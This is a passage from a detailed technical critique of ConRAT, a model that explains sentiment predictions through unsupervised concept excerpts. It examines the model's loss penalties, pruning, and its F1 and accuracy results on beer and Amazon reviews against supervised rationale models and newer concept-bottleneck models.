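ConRAT uses the same weights $\alpha_k$ for every text. A concept's contribution to the prediction depends on its class scores as well as on $\alpha_k$, although Antognini and Faltings interpret $\alpha_k$ alone as the degree of contribution. In the example, aroma has a smaller weight than body but a larger effect on the prediction. The latent rating model of Wang and colleagues gave each reviewer a separate set of weights, since some guests care more about location than others. ConRAT can express such differences only through the class scores, and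 only if the words of the excerpt show the reviewer's priorities.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola multiply the presence of a concept by a weight that may vary with the input. ConRAT fits this form if $s_k$ is the presence and $\alpha_kP_k$ is the weight, which varies because $P_k$ depends on the words. But ConRAT lacks two of their safeguards. Their training penalizes weights that change abruptly between similar inputs, while nothing in ConRAT's training prevents "light watery body" and "thin watery body" from getting very different class scores. They also require any fixed multipliers in the sum to be positive, so that a contribution keeps its sign, while ConRAT's formulas don't restrict the sign of $\alpha_k$. If $\alpha_1$ were −0.6, praise for the aroma would count against a positive rating. An explanation therefore needs to show the product $\alpha_kP_k$, not just the class scores.

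### Keeping the excerpts apart

The overall label gives the three concepts no reason to select different passages. Unlike the Multi-Target Masker, ConRAT chooses the words for each concept separately, so two concepts can land on the same passage. An overlap penalty discourages this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{overlap}=\|MM^{\top}-\ell\cdot\mathbb{1}\|_F^2$$

$M$ is the table of all the masks, with one row per concept and one column per word, and $M^{\top}$ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. The entry for concepts $j$ and $k$ in $MM^{\top}$ is the number of words their excerpts share. On the diagonal, each excerpt meets itself, which gives $\ell$. Subtracting $\ell$ times the identity matrix $\mathbb{1}$ (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) removes these entries, and the squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of whatever remains. If two excerpts of three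 words share one word, the calculation is

$$\left\|\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\right\|_F^2=1^2+1^2=2$$

The penalty is 0 if the excerpts are disjoint, 8 if they share two words and 18 if they coincide. Because the formula squares each overlap, one large overlap adds more to the penalty than several small ones. The formula also penalizes excerpts that run off the end of the text. An excerpt with only two words left has a 2 on the diagonal instead of a 3, which adds 1 to the penalty.

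The penalty for two identical ten-word excerpts is 200. Antognini and Faltings multiply it by 0.05, which adds 10 to the loss if they don't rescale it in some other way. Guessing a label at random gives a loss of 0.69. A single shared word adds 0.1. The penalty therefore strongly discourages exact duplicates, but neighboring excerpts can still share a word or two if it helps the prediction.

The overlap penalty depends only on positions, so it can't detect two passages with the same meaning. The review of the tart beer calls it "an absolutely fantastic beer" and then says "i would drink this like nobody's business". These passages share no words, but both are general praise. A second penalty, for diversity, compares the vectors that the selector computed for the excerpts:

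$$\mathcal{L}_{div}=\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\cos(H_{C_j},H_{C_k})$$

The penalty is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of concepts. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If the two passages of praise have a similarity of 0.9, and their similarities to a passage about aroma are 0.2 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.4. Replacing one passage of praise with one about taste would probably lower it.

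The penalty can fall below zero, but with many concepts it can't fall far, because they can't all point in opposite directions. If every $H_{C_k}$ is scaled to length 1, the squared length of their sum is $K+K(K-1)\mathcal{L}_{div}$. A squared length is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}_{div}$ can't be lower than $-1/(K-1)$. The minimum is −1 for two concepts, −0.25 for five and about −0.11 for ten. Antognini and Faltings also multiply this penalty by 0.05, so with five concepts the best and worst values differ by only 0.06 in the loss. Even so, removing either penalty made the excerpts match the human annotations much less well.

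According to Antognini and Faltings, the diversity penalty also encourages fidelity, meaning that the concepts preserve relevant information. But the formula doesn't contain the label, so an irrelevant excerpt such as "bought it last" may satisfy the penalty just by being very different from the other excerpts. Any pressure towards relevant passages has to come from the prediction loss. Training can also reduce the penalty without changing any excerpt, by making the selector give similar passages less similar vectors. The predictor computes its own vectors, $h'_{C_k}$, which the penalty doesn't compare.

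Neither penalty includes the presence scores. If only present concepts counted, the model could eliminate both penalties by marking one concept as present and the rest as absent, which would make it an ordinary rationale model with several unused slots. EDUCE can lower its concept loss by switching concepts off, but in ConRAT this affects only the prediction. ConRAT may still use a single concept if that predicts the label best, but doing so doesn't reduce the penalties. The penalties also apply to the excerpts of absent concepts, so other excerpts are penalized for overlapping "Bought it last" even though the predictor doesn't use it.

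Training minimizes the sum

$$\mathcal{L}_{pred}+0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{overlap}+0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{div}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the true label. If the invented review is labelled "positive", the prediction loss is 0.55. The excerpts don't overlap, and a mean similarity of 0.4 would add 0.02, for a total of 0.57. Antognini and Faltings tried multipliers between 0.01 and 1 and tuned the model by its accuracy in predicting labels on separate reviews. The sentence annotations therefore didn't influence the settings.

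### The same concept in different reviews

Both penalties compare excerpts within one review. No term in ConRAT's loss compares excerpts from different reviews, although a concept should mean the same thing in every review. EDUCE's concept classifier does this directly, because it has to identify which slot an excerpt came from across the whole collection.

Most of ConRAT's parts don't distinguish between concepts either. All concepts share the predictor's network, $W$, and $b$, and the selector's formula has a single list of weights. Only the generator's scores and $\alpha_k$ are specific to a concept. As in EDUCE, two concepts with equal weights could exchange excerpts without changing the prediction, and neither of ConRAT's penalties would change.

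When the weights differ, the exchange affects the prediction. If concept 1 selected the body and concept 2 the aroma in the invented review, the totals would be 1.7 and −0.4, and the probability of "positive" would rise from 0.57 to 0.89. Reviews are harder to fit when the aroma sometimes counts for 0.6 and sometimes for 1.0, so training favors consistency to the extent that the weights differ, but they don't have to differ.

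The rest depends on the generator, which uses the same parameters for every review and so tends to give similar passages similar scores. It also starts with GloVe word vectors, which are based on general text and partly capture which words are similar. But the generator is a recurrent network, which can also learn roughly where each word falls in a review, so it could still assign concepts by position.

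In their illustration of the tart-beer review, Antognini and Faltings call the five concepts mouthfeel, aroma, appearance, taste and overall. They chose these names themselves, because the model only numbers its concepts.

### A teacher that reads the whole review

Antognini and Faltings describe two optional additions. One is *knowledge distillation*, in which a second model learns to imitate the output of a first. The first model, the teacher, is a simple recurrent network much like ConRAT's predictor. It trains on the same reviews and labels but reads the entire text. ConRAT's loss gets one more term:

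$$0.5\,(\hat y_T-\hat y_f)^2$$

Here $\hat y_T$ is the teacher's prediction and $\hat y_f$ is ConRAT's. If these are probabilities that a review is positive, and the teacher's prediction for the invented review is 0.9, ConRAT's 0.57 adds about 0.05 to the loss.

The teacher adds information to the label without requiring extra annotation. A glowing review and a lukewarm one can both be labelled "positive", while the teacher might give them 0.98 and 0.6. If ConRAT gives the lukewarm review 0.8, training on the label raises that score, while training on the teacher's output lowers it. The teacher doesn't indicate which words concern the aroma, because it was trained on the same overall labels.

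The introspective generator in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* also uses a classifier that reads the full text, but it needs that classifier's output for every new prediction. ConRAT uses its teacher only during training. After training, its generator still reads the whole review to select the excerpts, but its predictor receives only those excerpts.

### Pruning

The other addition is to remove some concepts after training, because a review can be too short to fit every excerpt without overlap. Ten excerpts of 20 words need 200 words, but the average beer review has only 184. Antognini and Faltings measure the average overlap between the masks of each pair of concepts on validation reviews, then keep the concepts that overlap least with the others. For beer, they trained ten concepts and kept five, the same as the number of annotated aspects.

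To compute the new prediction, pruning replaces the selector's decisions by setting $s_k$ to 1 for every concept it keeps and to 0 for every concept it removes. A pruned ConRAT therefore shows the same five concepts for every review and can no longer mark one as absent when the reviewer never mentioned it. If pruning kept concept 3 in the invented example, "bought it last" would count towards the rating. The selector still affects which concepts form during training.

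Pruning also ignores how useful a concept is, because it measures neither $\alpha_k$ nor the effect on the prediction. A concept that always selects the date of purchase would rarely overlap with others, so it would probably survive. Pruning can also remove good concepts because they overlap. Suppose concepts 1 and 2 both select the aroma passage, concepts 3, 4 and 5 overlap with nothing, and the researcher wants to keep three. If all five are ranked only once, pruning removes both 1 and 2 because they have the highest overlap, and the explanation no longer includes the aroma. Removing one concept at a time and measuring the overlap again after each removal would avoid this.

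### ConRAT with one concept

With $K=1$, ConRAT becomes a special case of a rationale model. The overlap and similarity penalties no longer apply because there is no second excerpt to compare. If the selector marks the one concept as present, the prediction is the softmax of $\alpha_1P_1$, and $\alpha_1$ only rescales the class scores. This leaves the generator and predictor of Lei and colleagues, with a fixed block of text in place of their penalties for length and gaps.

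ConRAT also has the weakness of those models. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives an extreme example in which the generator selects the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then infer the label from the position of the selected word, whatever the word means. Fixing the excerpt length doesn't prevent this, because the generator could select the first ten words for one label and the last ten for the other. The complement predictor in that paper guards against such signals, but ConRAT doesn't have one. Adding more concepts doesn't rule them out either, because an excerpt that carries such a signal need not overlap with the others.

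### What the design assumes

ConRAT trains only on overall labels, but its design includes several assumptions about how people write reviews. One is that every concept takes up the same number of words. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer describes the smell of a Scottish ale as "malted milk chocolate and hazelnuts; rather bready". With its heading and punctuation, the remark is ten words long and fits a ten-word excerpt. A twenty-word excerpt would also include ten words about the appearance or the taste. In the review of the tart beer, the passage about the smell is more than thirty words long, so a ten-word excerpt leaves out most of it.

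The design also allows only one excerpt per concept. If a reviewer describes the smell, then the taste, then the smell again, the aroma concept can cover only one of the two passages about smell. The other is either left out or goes to a different concept, which splits the aspect in two. The Multi-Target Masker avoids this problem because it can assign words to aroma anywhere in the review.

Finally, ConRAT assumes that the effects of the excerpts add up. The predictor scores each excerpt separately, so one excerpt can't change how another is scored. Another beer reviewer quoted in the paper points out that the beer is an IPA, "not a double or imperial", and calls it awesome for its category. If one excerpt contains that remark and another describes a medium body, the predictor can add their scores, but it can't adjust the score for body to the standards of an ordinary IPA. The generator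 takes the whole review as input, so the remark can affect which passage it selects for body. The table of contributions shows how the selected excerpts combine, but not what led the generator to select them.

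## Do the excerpts match the aspects people recognise?

Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT on 50,000 beer reviews with only the overall label, then tested it on the 994 reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect. Pruning reduced its ten concepts to five, which they matched by hand to the annotated aspects: appearance, aroma, palate, taste and "overall" (the reviewer's general verdict).

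The comparison models are four supervised rationale models, each trained five times, once on the ratings for each aspect. They select one block of text, as long as one of ConRAT's excerpts, and use the same kind of recurrent network as ConRAT. The table shows F1 against the annotations, averaged over the five aspects.

| Model | 20 words | 10 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 24.9 | 23.2 | 16.4 |
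| With complement predictor | 25.0 | 18.6 | 11.2 |
| Introspective, with complement predictor | 21.3 | 14.3 | 11.3 |
| InvRAT | 34.8 | 25.5 | 18.1 |
| ConRAT | 44.9 | 28.0 | 17.5 |

ConRAT led InvRAT by 10.1 points with 20-word excerpts and by 2.5 with 10-word excerpts, but fell slightly behind with 5-word excerpts. The abstract says that ConRAT outperforms methods trained on each aspect label, but the 5-word results appear only in an appendix. Antognini's thesis more cautiously calls ConRAT "competitive" with the supervised models in a table caption. The paper gives one figure per model and excerpt length and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so a gap of two or three points could be due to chance.

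### Results by aspect

The next table compares ConRAT's F1 with that of the best rival for each aspect, which isn't always the same model.

| Aspect | 20 words: ConRAT | Best rival | 10 words: ConRAT | Best rival | 5 words: ConRAT | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 55.3 | 49.6 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 19.6 | 21.1 |
| Aroma | 33.6 | 26.9 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 19.7 |
| Palate | 32.3 | 24.1 | 17.3 | 20.6 | 13.7 | 17.2 |
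| Taste | 42.4 | 34.5 | 20.3 | 17.9 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| Overall | 60.7 | 39.2 | 44.9 | 40.7 | 32.2 | 25.7 |

With 20-word excerpts, ConRAT won on every aspect. With ten or five words, it lost on appearance, aroma and palate. Its largest lead, 21.5 points, was on the overall verdict at 20 words, but that is the only aspect for which all the models had the same label, so the lead doesn't show how well ConRAT does without aspect labels. On the other four aspects, ConRAT averages 40.9 to InvRAT's 33.8 at 20 words, 23.8 to 21.8 at ten, and 13.9 to 16.5 at five. At five words, even the basic model of Lei and colleagues does slightly better than ConRAT, averaging 14.1.

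The review of the Scottish ale, which has a heading before the passage on each aspect, shows examples of the errors. The basic model selected the same passage for aroma and palate, and InvRAT selected the wrong passages for palate and taste. ConRAT found a suitable passage for each aspect.

### How excerpt length limits the score

Even a model that always finds the right sentence can't get a perfect score if its excerpts have a fixed length. If people marked $m$ words and the excerpt has $\ell$ words, the highest possible F1 is

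$$F1_{max}=\frac{2\min(\ell,m)}{\ell+m}$$

When a ten-word excerpt is compared with 40 marked words, recall can't exceed 25%, which gives the F1 limit of 40% mentioned earlier. Most of the marked passages are shorter than 40 words. Precision divides the number of matching words by the excerpt length $\ell$, and recall divides it by the number of marked words $m$, so $m$ is roughly $\ell$ times precision over recall. For taste at 20 words, ConRAT had a precision of 56.5% and a recall of 33.9%, which implies about 33 marked words. The same calculation gives about 29 for the overall verdict, 22 for appearance, 18 for aroma and 16 for palate.

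With these lengths, the highest possible average F1 is about 87% for 20-word excerpts and 62% for ten-word ones. Much of ConRAT's fall from 44.9 to 28.0 is therefore due to the length limit. Its precision hardly changed, at 50.0% for 20 words, 48.1% for ten and 46.6% for five. InvRAT's precision was 41.8%, 47.1% and 46.4%. The two models were about equally precise at ten and five words, and ConRAT did better at 20 partly because InvRAT became less precise.

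About half of ConRAT's selected words lie in the right sentences. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (Li, Antognini and Faltings, 2022) divides each annotated review completely into five excerpts, which average 25.1 words. The annotated reviews must therefore average about 126 words, and a randomly placed excerpt would have a precision of roughly 19%. ConRAT is far above this level. The basic model is closer to it at 30.7%, and its precision for taste, 28.1%, is close to the 26% that random placement would give. With five words, its precision for taste was only 5.5%, well below chance, so it must have selected some other part of the review.

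### Matching concepts to aspects by hand

ConRAT numbers its concepts but doesn't name them, so someone has to decide which one to score as aroma. There are 120 ways to pair five concepts with five aspects. Antognini and Faltings write that they matched each concept to the closest aspect. Li and colleagues, who follow the same procedure, say they chose the pairing with the best F1. The test annotations therefore helped to set the score.

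If one pairing applies to all 994 reviews, choosing it can't make random excerpts match well. But it does remove the penalty for swapping aspects, an error that lowers the rivals' scores. Suppose a model trained on aroma ratings selects the taste passage in 70% of reviews, and a model trained on taste ratings selects the aroma passage equally often. Each is right at most 30% of the time, but each would be right 70% of the time if a researcher could swap their names after seeing the results. Antognini and Faltings report that the rivals did often swap the passages for aroma, palate and taste.

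A model asked for evidence about aroma is wrong if it returns a sentence about taste, whereas ConRAT's concepts have no names to match, which is a reason to score the models differently. But the two scores then measure different things. The rivals are scored on finding a specified aspect, and ConRAT is scored on dividing the review in a way that people can label afterwards. Scoring the rivals again with the best pairing would show how much of the gap this difference explains, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

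### Training on correlated ratings

Antognini and Faltings kept the correlated ratings of the full collection because those ratings reflect how people really rate beers. They also tested five aspects instead of the usual three, and describe the whole setting as more challenging.

Because the aspect ratings are correlated, a model trained on the aroma rating does almost as well by reading about taste. Antognini and Faltings suggest that this is why the rival supervised models scored poorly. ConRAT has to select several different excerpts, so a single misleading passage can't fill them all. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by repeating the experiment on decorrelated reviews.

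The comparison is fair for someone who has only the raw collection, but it doesn't show that aspect labels are generally less useful than an overall label. On decorrelated beer reviews, *MARE* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) reports an average F1 over three aspects of 65.6 for the basic rationale model when it isn't required to select one block, and 88.8 for the paper's own model, which also uses aspect labels.

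Correlated ratings may not be the whole explanation, because Chang and colleagues designed InvRAT to exclude words that only happen to correlate with the label. InvRAT had the best average of the methods compared with ConRAT, but with 20-word excerpts its F1 was only 26.9 for aroma and 24.1 for palate, while ConRAT scored 33.6 and 32.3.

### Finding the aspects without any label

ConRAT's excerpts match the aspect annotations much better than chance, even though the model is trained with only the overall label. Li and colleagues, two of whom also created ConRAT, provide evidence that the label is not what led the model to the aspects.

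They built a similar model that selects passages of variable length, and trained one version without labels, using a loss that makes excerpts for the same concept similar across reviews and excerpts for different concepts dissimilar. This version can't predict a rating, but after the usual matching by hand, its excerpts averaged an F1 of 45.0. The version trained only to predict the overall label scored 42.4, and one trained in three stages with both objectives scored 45.6. The version without labels did better than the label-only version on appearance, aroma and taste, but worse on palate and slightly worse on the overall verdict. At least in this collection, a model can find passages that people recognise without training on the label.

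It could use similarities in wording, which would be a good sign, or it could use the order in which people describe a beer. According to *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), the first sentence of a BeerAdvocate review is usually about appearance. Many reviewers then discuss smell, taste and feel before giving a verdict. If a review followed this order exactly, with passages of the average lengths estimated above, cutting it into five equal blocks would give an average F1 of about 86%.

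Real reviews are much less regular, so such a method would score lower on them, perhaps much lower. That score would be easy to measure, but neither Antognini and Faltings nor Li and colleagues report a baseline that uses position alone. Without one, it's hard to say how far ConRAT recognises what a passage is about.

### What people understand from an excerpt

Antognini and Faltings also showed the excerpts to crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, one at a time and without the rest of the review. The workers had to say which of the five aspects each excerpt described and whether the opinion was positive or negative. An answer counted as correct only if both parts were right, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The main study used 5,000 excerpts, 100 for each combination of aspect, model and length. The appendix adds five-word excerpts, for a total of 7,500.

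ConRAT had the highest success rate and InvRAT came second. For every model, workers made the most mistakes on aroma and palate, and Antognini and Faltings suspect the workers confused these aspects with taste. With 100 excerpts per combination, the standard error of a single success rate can reach 5 percentage points, so the averages over aspects are more reliable than the differences between models on a single aspect.

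The test comes from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, which also introduced CAR, the model that looks for evidence on both sides. The test is hard for a model that selects only words like "fantastic", because it requires the aspect as well as the sentiment. The original study used three beer aspects, and general praise didn't fit any of them. In the ConRAT study, general praise fits "overall", the aspect on which ConRAT agreed best with the annotations.

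The questions can also be easier than they look. When a ten-word excerpt begins with the heading "smell :", the worker can read the aspect from the heading. And because the aspect ratings are correlated, a worker who senses that the reviewer liked the beer will usually guess the right sentiment for the aspect too.

### The number of concepts and the parts of the model

Antognini and Faltings also trained versions with five and twenty concepts instead of ten, and again kept five for the test. The table shows average F1.

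| Concepts in training | 20-word excerpts | 10-word excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.4 | 26.9 |
| 10 | 44.9 | 28.0 |
| 20 | 32.8 | 20.7 |

The version with five concepts needs no pruning and still scores higher than InvRAT at both lengths. Twenty concepts are too many. Twenty excerpts of 20 words contain 400 words, more than twice the length of an average review, so they have to overlap. Antognini and Faltings think the concepts corresponding to aspects overlap with one another, so the five left after pruning match the aspects less well. In a collection without annotations, a researcher wouldn't see this or know to keep five concepts.

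They then removed parts of the model one at a time, using five concepts and ten-word excerpts:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 47.6 | 19.2 | 26.9 |
| No overlap penalty | 31.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| No diversity penalty | 34.5 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| No selector | 43.1 | 15.0 | 21.4 |
| No teacher | 45.3 | 19.7 | 27.0 |

Without either penalty, ConRAT's F1 drops below the 23.2 of the basic rationale model, which was trained with a label for each aspect. The overall label alone evidently doesn't keep the concepts distinct. The teacher improves the predictions but makes no difference to the excerpts.

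The selector's effect is harder to understand. Pruning overrides the selector's decisions, so the selector can improve the main results only through its effect on training. Antognini and Faltings say that it reduces noise, because the model doesn't have to learn from concepts that a review never mentions. Removing it cut recall by more than a fifth but precision by less than a tenth. Because the excerpt length is fixed, the two fall by the same proportion for any single aspect. Their averages can fall by different proportions if most of the losses are on aspects with short passages, such as aroma and palate, where each missed word lowers recall more.

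### Evidence for and against a verdict

A second experiment tested whether ConRAT can find reasons both for and against a label. It used 24,000 Amazon electronics reviews, each labelled positive or negative and containing the headings "pros:" and "cons:". For 471 of them, Antognini and Faltings took the first 50 words after each heading as the correct answer. In a positive review, the pros support the label and the cons oppose it. ConRAT was trained without a teacher, and its excerpts had 30 words, which limits F1 to 75%. The table shows the F1 scores.

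| Model | Supporting evidence | Opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 23.8 | – |
| With complement predictor | 36.0 | – |
| Introspective, with complement predictor | 16.2 | – |
| InvRAT | 32.4 | – |
| ConRAT, one concept | 41.3 | – |
| CAR | 24.2 | 32.2 |
| ConRAT, two concepts | 24.6 | 6.5 |
| ConRAT, four concepts, two kept | 33.9 | 21.6 |
| ConRAT, six concepts, two kept | 36.6 | 23.6 |

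ConRAT did best on supporting evidence but trailed CAR on opposing evidence. CAR trains a separate generator for each side, while nothing in ConRAT's loss rewards finding opposing evidence. When trained with only two concepts, ConRAT found almost none. Training six concepts and keeping the two that overlapped least helped a great deal. Antognini and Faltings attribute the improvement to the different words people use in pros and cons. However, this selection step measures only overlap in position, so it may simply have kept two concepts that select from different parts of the review.

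CAR's scores are puzzling because they reverse the pattern in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, where CAR scored 46.4 for supporting evidence and 23.1 for opposing evidence on Amazon electronics reviews. That experiment used an older collection and let CAR select separate words, about 21% of the text for one side and 10% for the other. Changing the set-up was enough to halve one of CAR's scores, so a ranking from a single set-up deserves little confidence.

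### The one-concept version and the basic rationale model

The most surprising result in the Amazon experiment is the gap of 17.5 points between ConRAT with one concept and the model of Lei and colleagues. The use of several concepts can't explain this gap. With one concept, ConRAT is nominally a special case of a rationale model, and neither penalty applies. There was no teacher, and both models selected a block of 30 words and predicted 75.5% of the labels correctly.

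The selector is one remaining difference. If it marks an excerpt as absent, the predictor receives no words and can't adapt to a bad selection. Removing the selector lowered the score by 5.5 points on beer reviews with five concepts, but nobody has measured its effect with one concept.

Chance in training could account for more. Rationale models have a known problem called *interlocking*. The predictor adapts to whatever the generator selects early on, so a better passage at first produces a larger error, and the generator returns to the worse one. Li and colleagues describe this as getting stuck in a suboptimal equilibrium. Two runs of the same model could get stuck in different equilibria.

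The tuning procedure couldn't correct for this, because Antognini and Faltings tried 16 random settings per model and chose among them by prediction accuracy. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) shows why accuracy is a poor guide. On hotel reviews, the basic model's predictor had learned to classify the words its generator selected, but not the full reviews. For cleanliness, it called every full review negative. The Amazon results are consistent with this. The two rivals with accuracies above 75% had F1 scores of 23.8 and 16.2, while two less accurate ones, at 70.0% and 71.5%, scored 36.0 and 32.4.

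This also matters for the beer results, which compare ConRAT, trained on the overall label, with other people's models trained on aspect labels. The comparison leaves out ConRAT with one concept, trained separately on each aspect label. If this version beat the basic model by 17.5 points, as it did on Amazon, its average F1 with 20 words would be 42.4, close to the full ConRAT's 44.9. The Amazon and beer collections are too different for this to be a forecast, but differences in implementation could explain much of the full ConRAT's lead over the basic model.

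### ConRAT in later comparisons

No independent replication of these experiments appears to have been published. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) includes ConRAT as a baseline, but its figures for ConRAT are identical to the original ones and leave out the overall aspect. Its own method, which looks for concepts inside an already trained classifier, has a reported average F1 of 47.0, compared with 40.9 for ConRAT.

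This comparison is even less balanced than the original one. In the rows marked 20, ConRAT selects 20 words per concept, while COCKATIEL has 20 concepts and no such limit on the text each can cover. For each aspect, Jourdan and colleagues searched the whole annotated collection for the concept with the best F1. They write that COCKATIEL is better on precision, recall and F1, but in these rows its precision is 40.6% and ConRAT's is 43.8%. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) repeats COCKATIEL's description of ConRAT as an advance on EDUCE.

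Other papers could have tested ConRAT but did not. Li and colleagues compare their three training methods only with one another. Jiang and colleagues' tables of beer results include only models trained on aspect labels. In 2025, Sun and colleagues compared four methods that find their own concepts, including COCKATIEL but not ConRAT.

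## What does the missing supervision cost in accuracy?

Whether a model selects the words people expect does not show how well it predicts ratings. Leaving out concept and aspect labels could lower accuracy in several ways, and each needs its own comparison. The accuracy lost by predicting through concepts is the gap between the model and one that reads the full text and has the same labels. The accuracy lost on the overall rating because aspect labels are missing is the gap to a model that also has those labels. For the ratings of individual aspects, the loss is the gap to a model trained on those ratings.

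### Predicting through concepts instead of the full text

Bouchacourt and Denoyer compared EDUCE with a recurrent network that reads the whole text. They also tested a version that predicts from presence scores but trains without the concept loss, which separates the drop in accuracy due to predicting from presence scores from the drop due to the concept loss.

| Model | DBpedia | AGNews |
|---|---|---|
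| Full text | 98.75% | 92.08% |
| Presence scores, no concept loss | 97.4% | 88.2% |
| EDUCE | 97.0% | 87.5% |

EDUCE loses 1.75 points of accuracy on DBpedia and 4.6 on AGNews. On DBpedia, this more than doubles the error rate, from 1.25% to 3.0%. Most of the loss comes from replacing the text with ten binary scores, and making the concepts distinct lowers accuracy by only another 0.4 to 0.7 points. Ten binary scores have 1,024 possible combinations, which is plenty for DBpedia's 14 classes, but they don't record how confident the model was. The final classifier receives the same score of 1 whether the model gave the concept a probability near 100% or just over 50%.

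Replacing the concept loss with the sparsity penalty of 0.1 gave slightly lower accuracy, 96.5% and 86.3%. On beer reviews, EDUCE's mean squared error was 0.0119, against 0.0089 for the full-text network, which is a typical error of about 0.55 stars instead of 0.47. Both networks were trained on all five ratings, so predicting through concepts reduces accuracy even when aspect labels are available.

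ConRAT's predictor receives words, so it should lose less accuracy. It predicted 91.35% of overall beer ratings correctly with 20-word excerpts, 91.25% with ten-word excerpts and 90.4% with five-word excerpts. Its teacher, which reads the full review, scored 91.4%, but ConRAT had learned to imitate that teacher. Antognini and Faltings also trained a version with five concepts and ten-word excerpts. It scored 89.6% with the teacher and 86.5% when trained on the labels alone, almost five points below the full-text model. They don't report how the main version, which prunes ten concepts to five, scores without a teacher.

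### Concept models from 2026

Recent models have a much smaller accuracy gap on AGNews. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) attaches small modules to several layers of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Each module turns its layer's output into concept values, and the final classifier receives only summaries of these values. The concepts have no labels of their own, and a language model proposes names for them after training.

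*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao et al., 2026) starts from a frozen language model and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, most of them zero for any given text. A small classifier on the same frozen model serves as the teacher. AnyBottle then adds features one by one, each time choosing the one that best accounts for the remaining differences from the teacher's output.

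| Model | Full-text reference | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| EDUCE | 92.1% | 87.5% |
| Gated Concept Adapters | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Gated Concept Adapters on a fine-tuned, frozen RoBERTa | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| AnyBottle | 90.5% | 90.4% |

Two other concept methods, CB-LLM and HI-Concept, scored 94.5% and 94.7% in the comparison by Ranjbar and colleagues. CB-LLM gets its concepts from an outside source instead of discovering them during training.

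The size of the accuracy gap depends on which model AnyBottle is compared with. AnyBottle comes within 0.2 points of its teacher, but the teacher can't adjust the underlying language model and scores about four points less than the fine-tuned RoBERTa. On PubMed-20k, where the task is to identify the role of sentences in medical abstracts, AnyBottle scored 76.0%, practically the same as its teacher. Stammer and colleagues also tried a teacher that takes its answers directly from a language model's next-word probabilities, without any training. With this teacher, AnyBottle reached only 43.8% on PubMed-20k, 16 points better than the teacher but 27 points worse than a linear classifier that used all the features.

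AGNews is also an easy test, with only four broad topics. On GoEmotions, whose texts are labelled with fine-grained emotions, Gated Concept Adapters had a macro F1 of 0.459, against 0.523 for RoBERTa. The largest losses were on rare emotions. Using a RoBERTa that had been fine-tuned and then frozen recovered most of the difference, with a score of 0.509, but using a frozen RoBERTa that had not been fine-tuned lowered the score to 0.380. The concepts therefore work best on a network that has already learned the task without them. For toxic comments, the F1 on the main label was 0.708 with concepts and 0.716 without. Both tasks allow several labels per text, so their supervision is richer than a single overall rating.

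As with EDUCE, the terms that keep concepts distinct do not cause the loss of accuracy. The adapters scored 0.451 on GoEmotions when trained without these terms, slightly less than the full model.

The newer models also pass much more information to the final classifier. EDUCE has ten concepts, each either present or absent. AnyBottle kept about 94 concepts for AGNews, each with a graded strength. In Gated Concept Adapters, the ten most used concepts account for half of all concept activity on AGNews and only 13% on GoEmotions. Better language models must explain part of the improvement since 2019, but some of it probably comes from using more concepts, which gives the reader more to inspect.

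### ConRAT's lead on the overall rating

ConRAT predicted the overall beer rating more accurately than all four supervised rationale models at every excerpt length. However, it keeps five excerpts and each of the other models selects one, so the models used different amounts of text.

| Excerpt length | Words ConRAT's predictor reads, at most | ConRAT | Words a rival's predictor reads | Best rival |
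|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 90.4% | 5 | 84.6% |
| 10 | 50 | 91.3% | 10 | 84.4% |
| 20 | 100 | 91.4% | 20 | 85.6% |

With 20-word excerpts, ConRAT can use more than half of an average 184-word review, but the extra text explains at most part of its lead. With five-word excerpts, it used at most 25 words and still scored almost five points higher than the best rival did with 20 words. More words didn't reliably help the rivals. The basic model of Lei and colleagues scored 80.8% with five words, 84.4% with ten and 81.1% with 20.

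The teacher matters more. Without it, the five-concept version of ConRAT scored 86.5% with up to 50 words, less than a point above the best rival at any length. These figures only narrowly support Antognini and Faltings's claim that ConRAT doesn't need the teacher to outperform other methods.

The margin is also hard to distinguish from chance. Every accuracy printed to two decimals for ConRAT on beer corresponds to a whole number of correctly classified reviews out of 994. For example, 91.35% is 908 reviews and 86.52% is 860. Accuracy therefore seems to have been measured on the 994 annotated reviews instead of the 5,000 set aside for testing. On 994 reviews, an accuracy of about 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, not counting variation between training runs.

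One rival to ConRAT, the introspective model with a complement predictor, uses the same teacher, but only to give its generator a predicted label. Yu and colleagues, who designed this model, found that it came within 1.4 points of a full-text classifier. In Antognini and Faltings's experiments, it scored between 5.8 and 10.5 points below the teacher, which they attribute to instability in its policy-gradient training. If so, more stable training might remove much of ConRAT's lead over it.

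None of these results measures how much aspect labels help predict the overall rating, because the competing models for this rating, like ConRAT, trained on overall labels alone. Testing this would require training ConRAT with and without the aspect ratings as additional targets, then comparing the two versions' accuracy on the overall rating.

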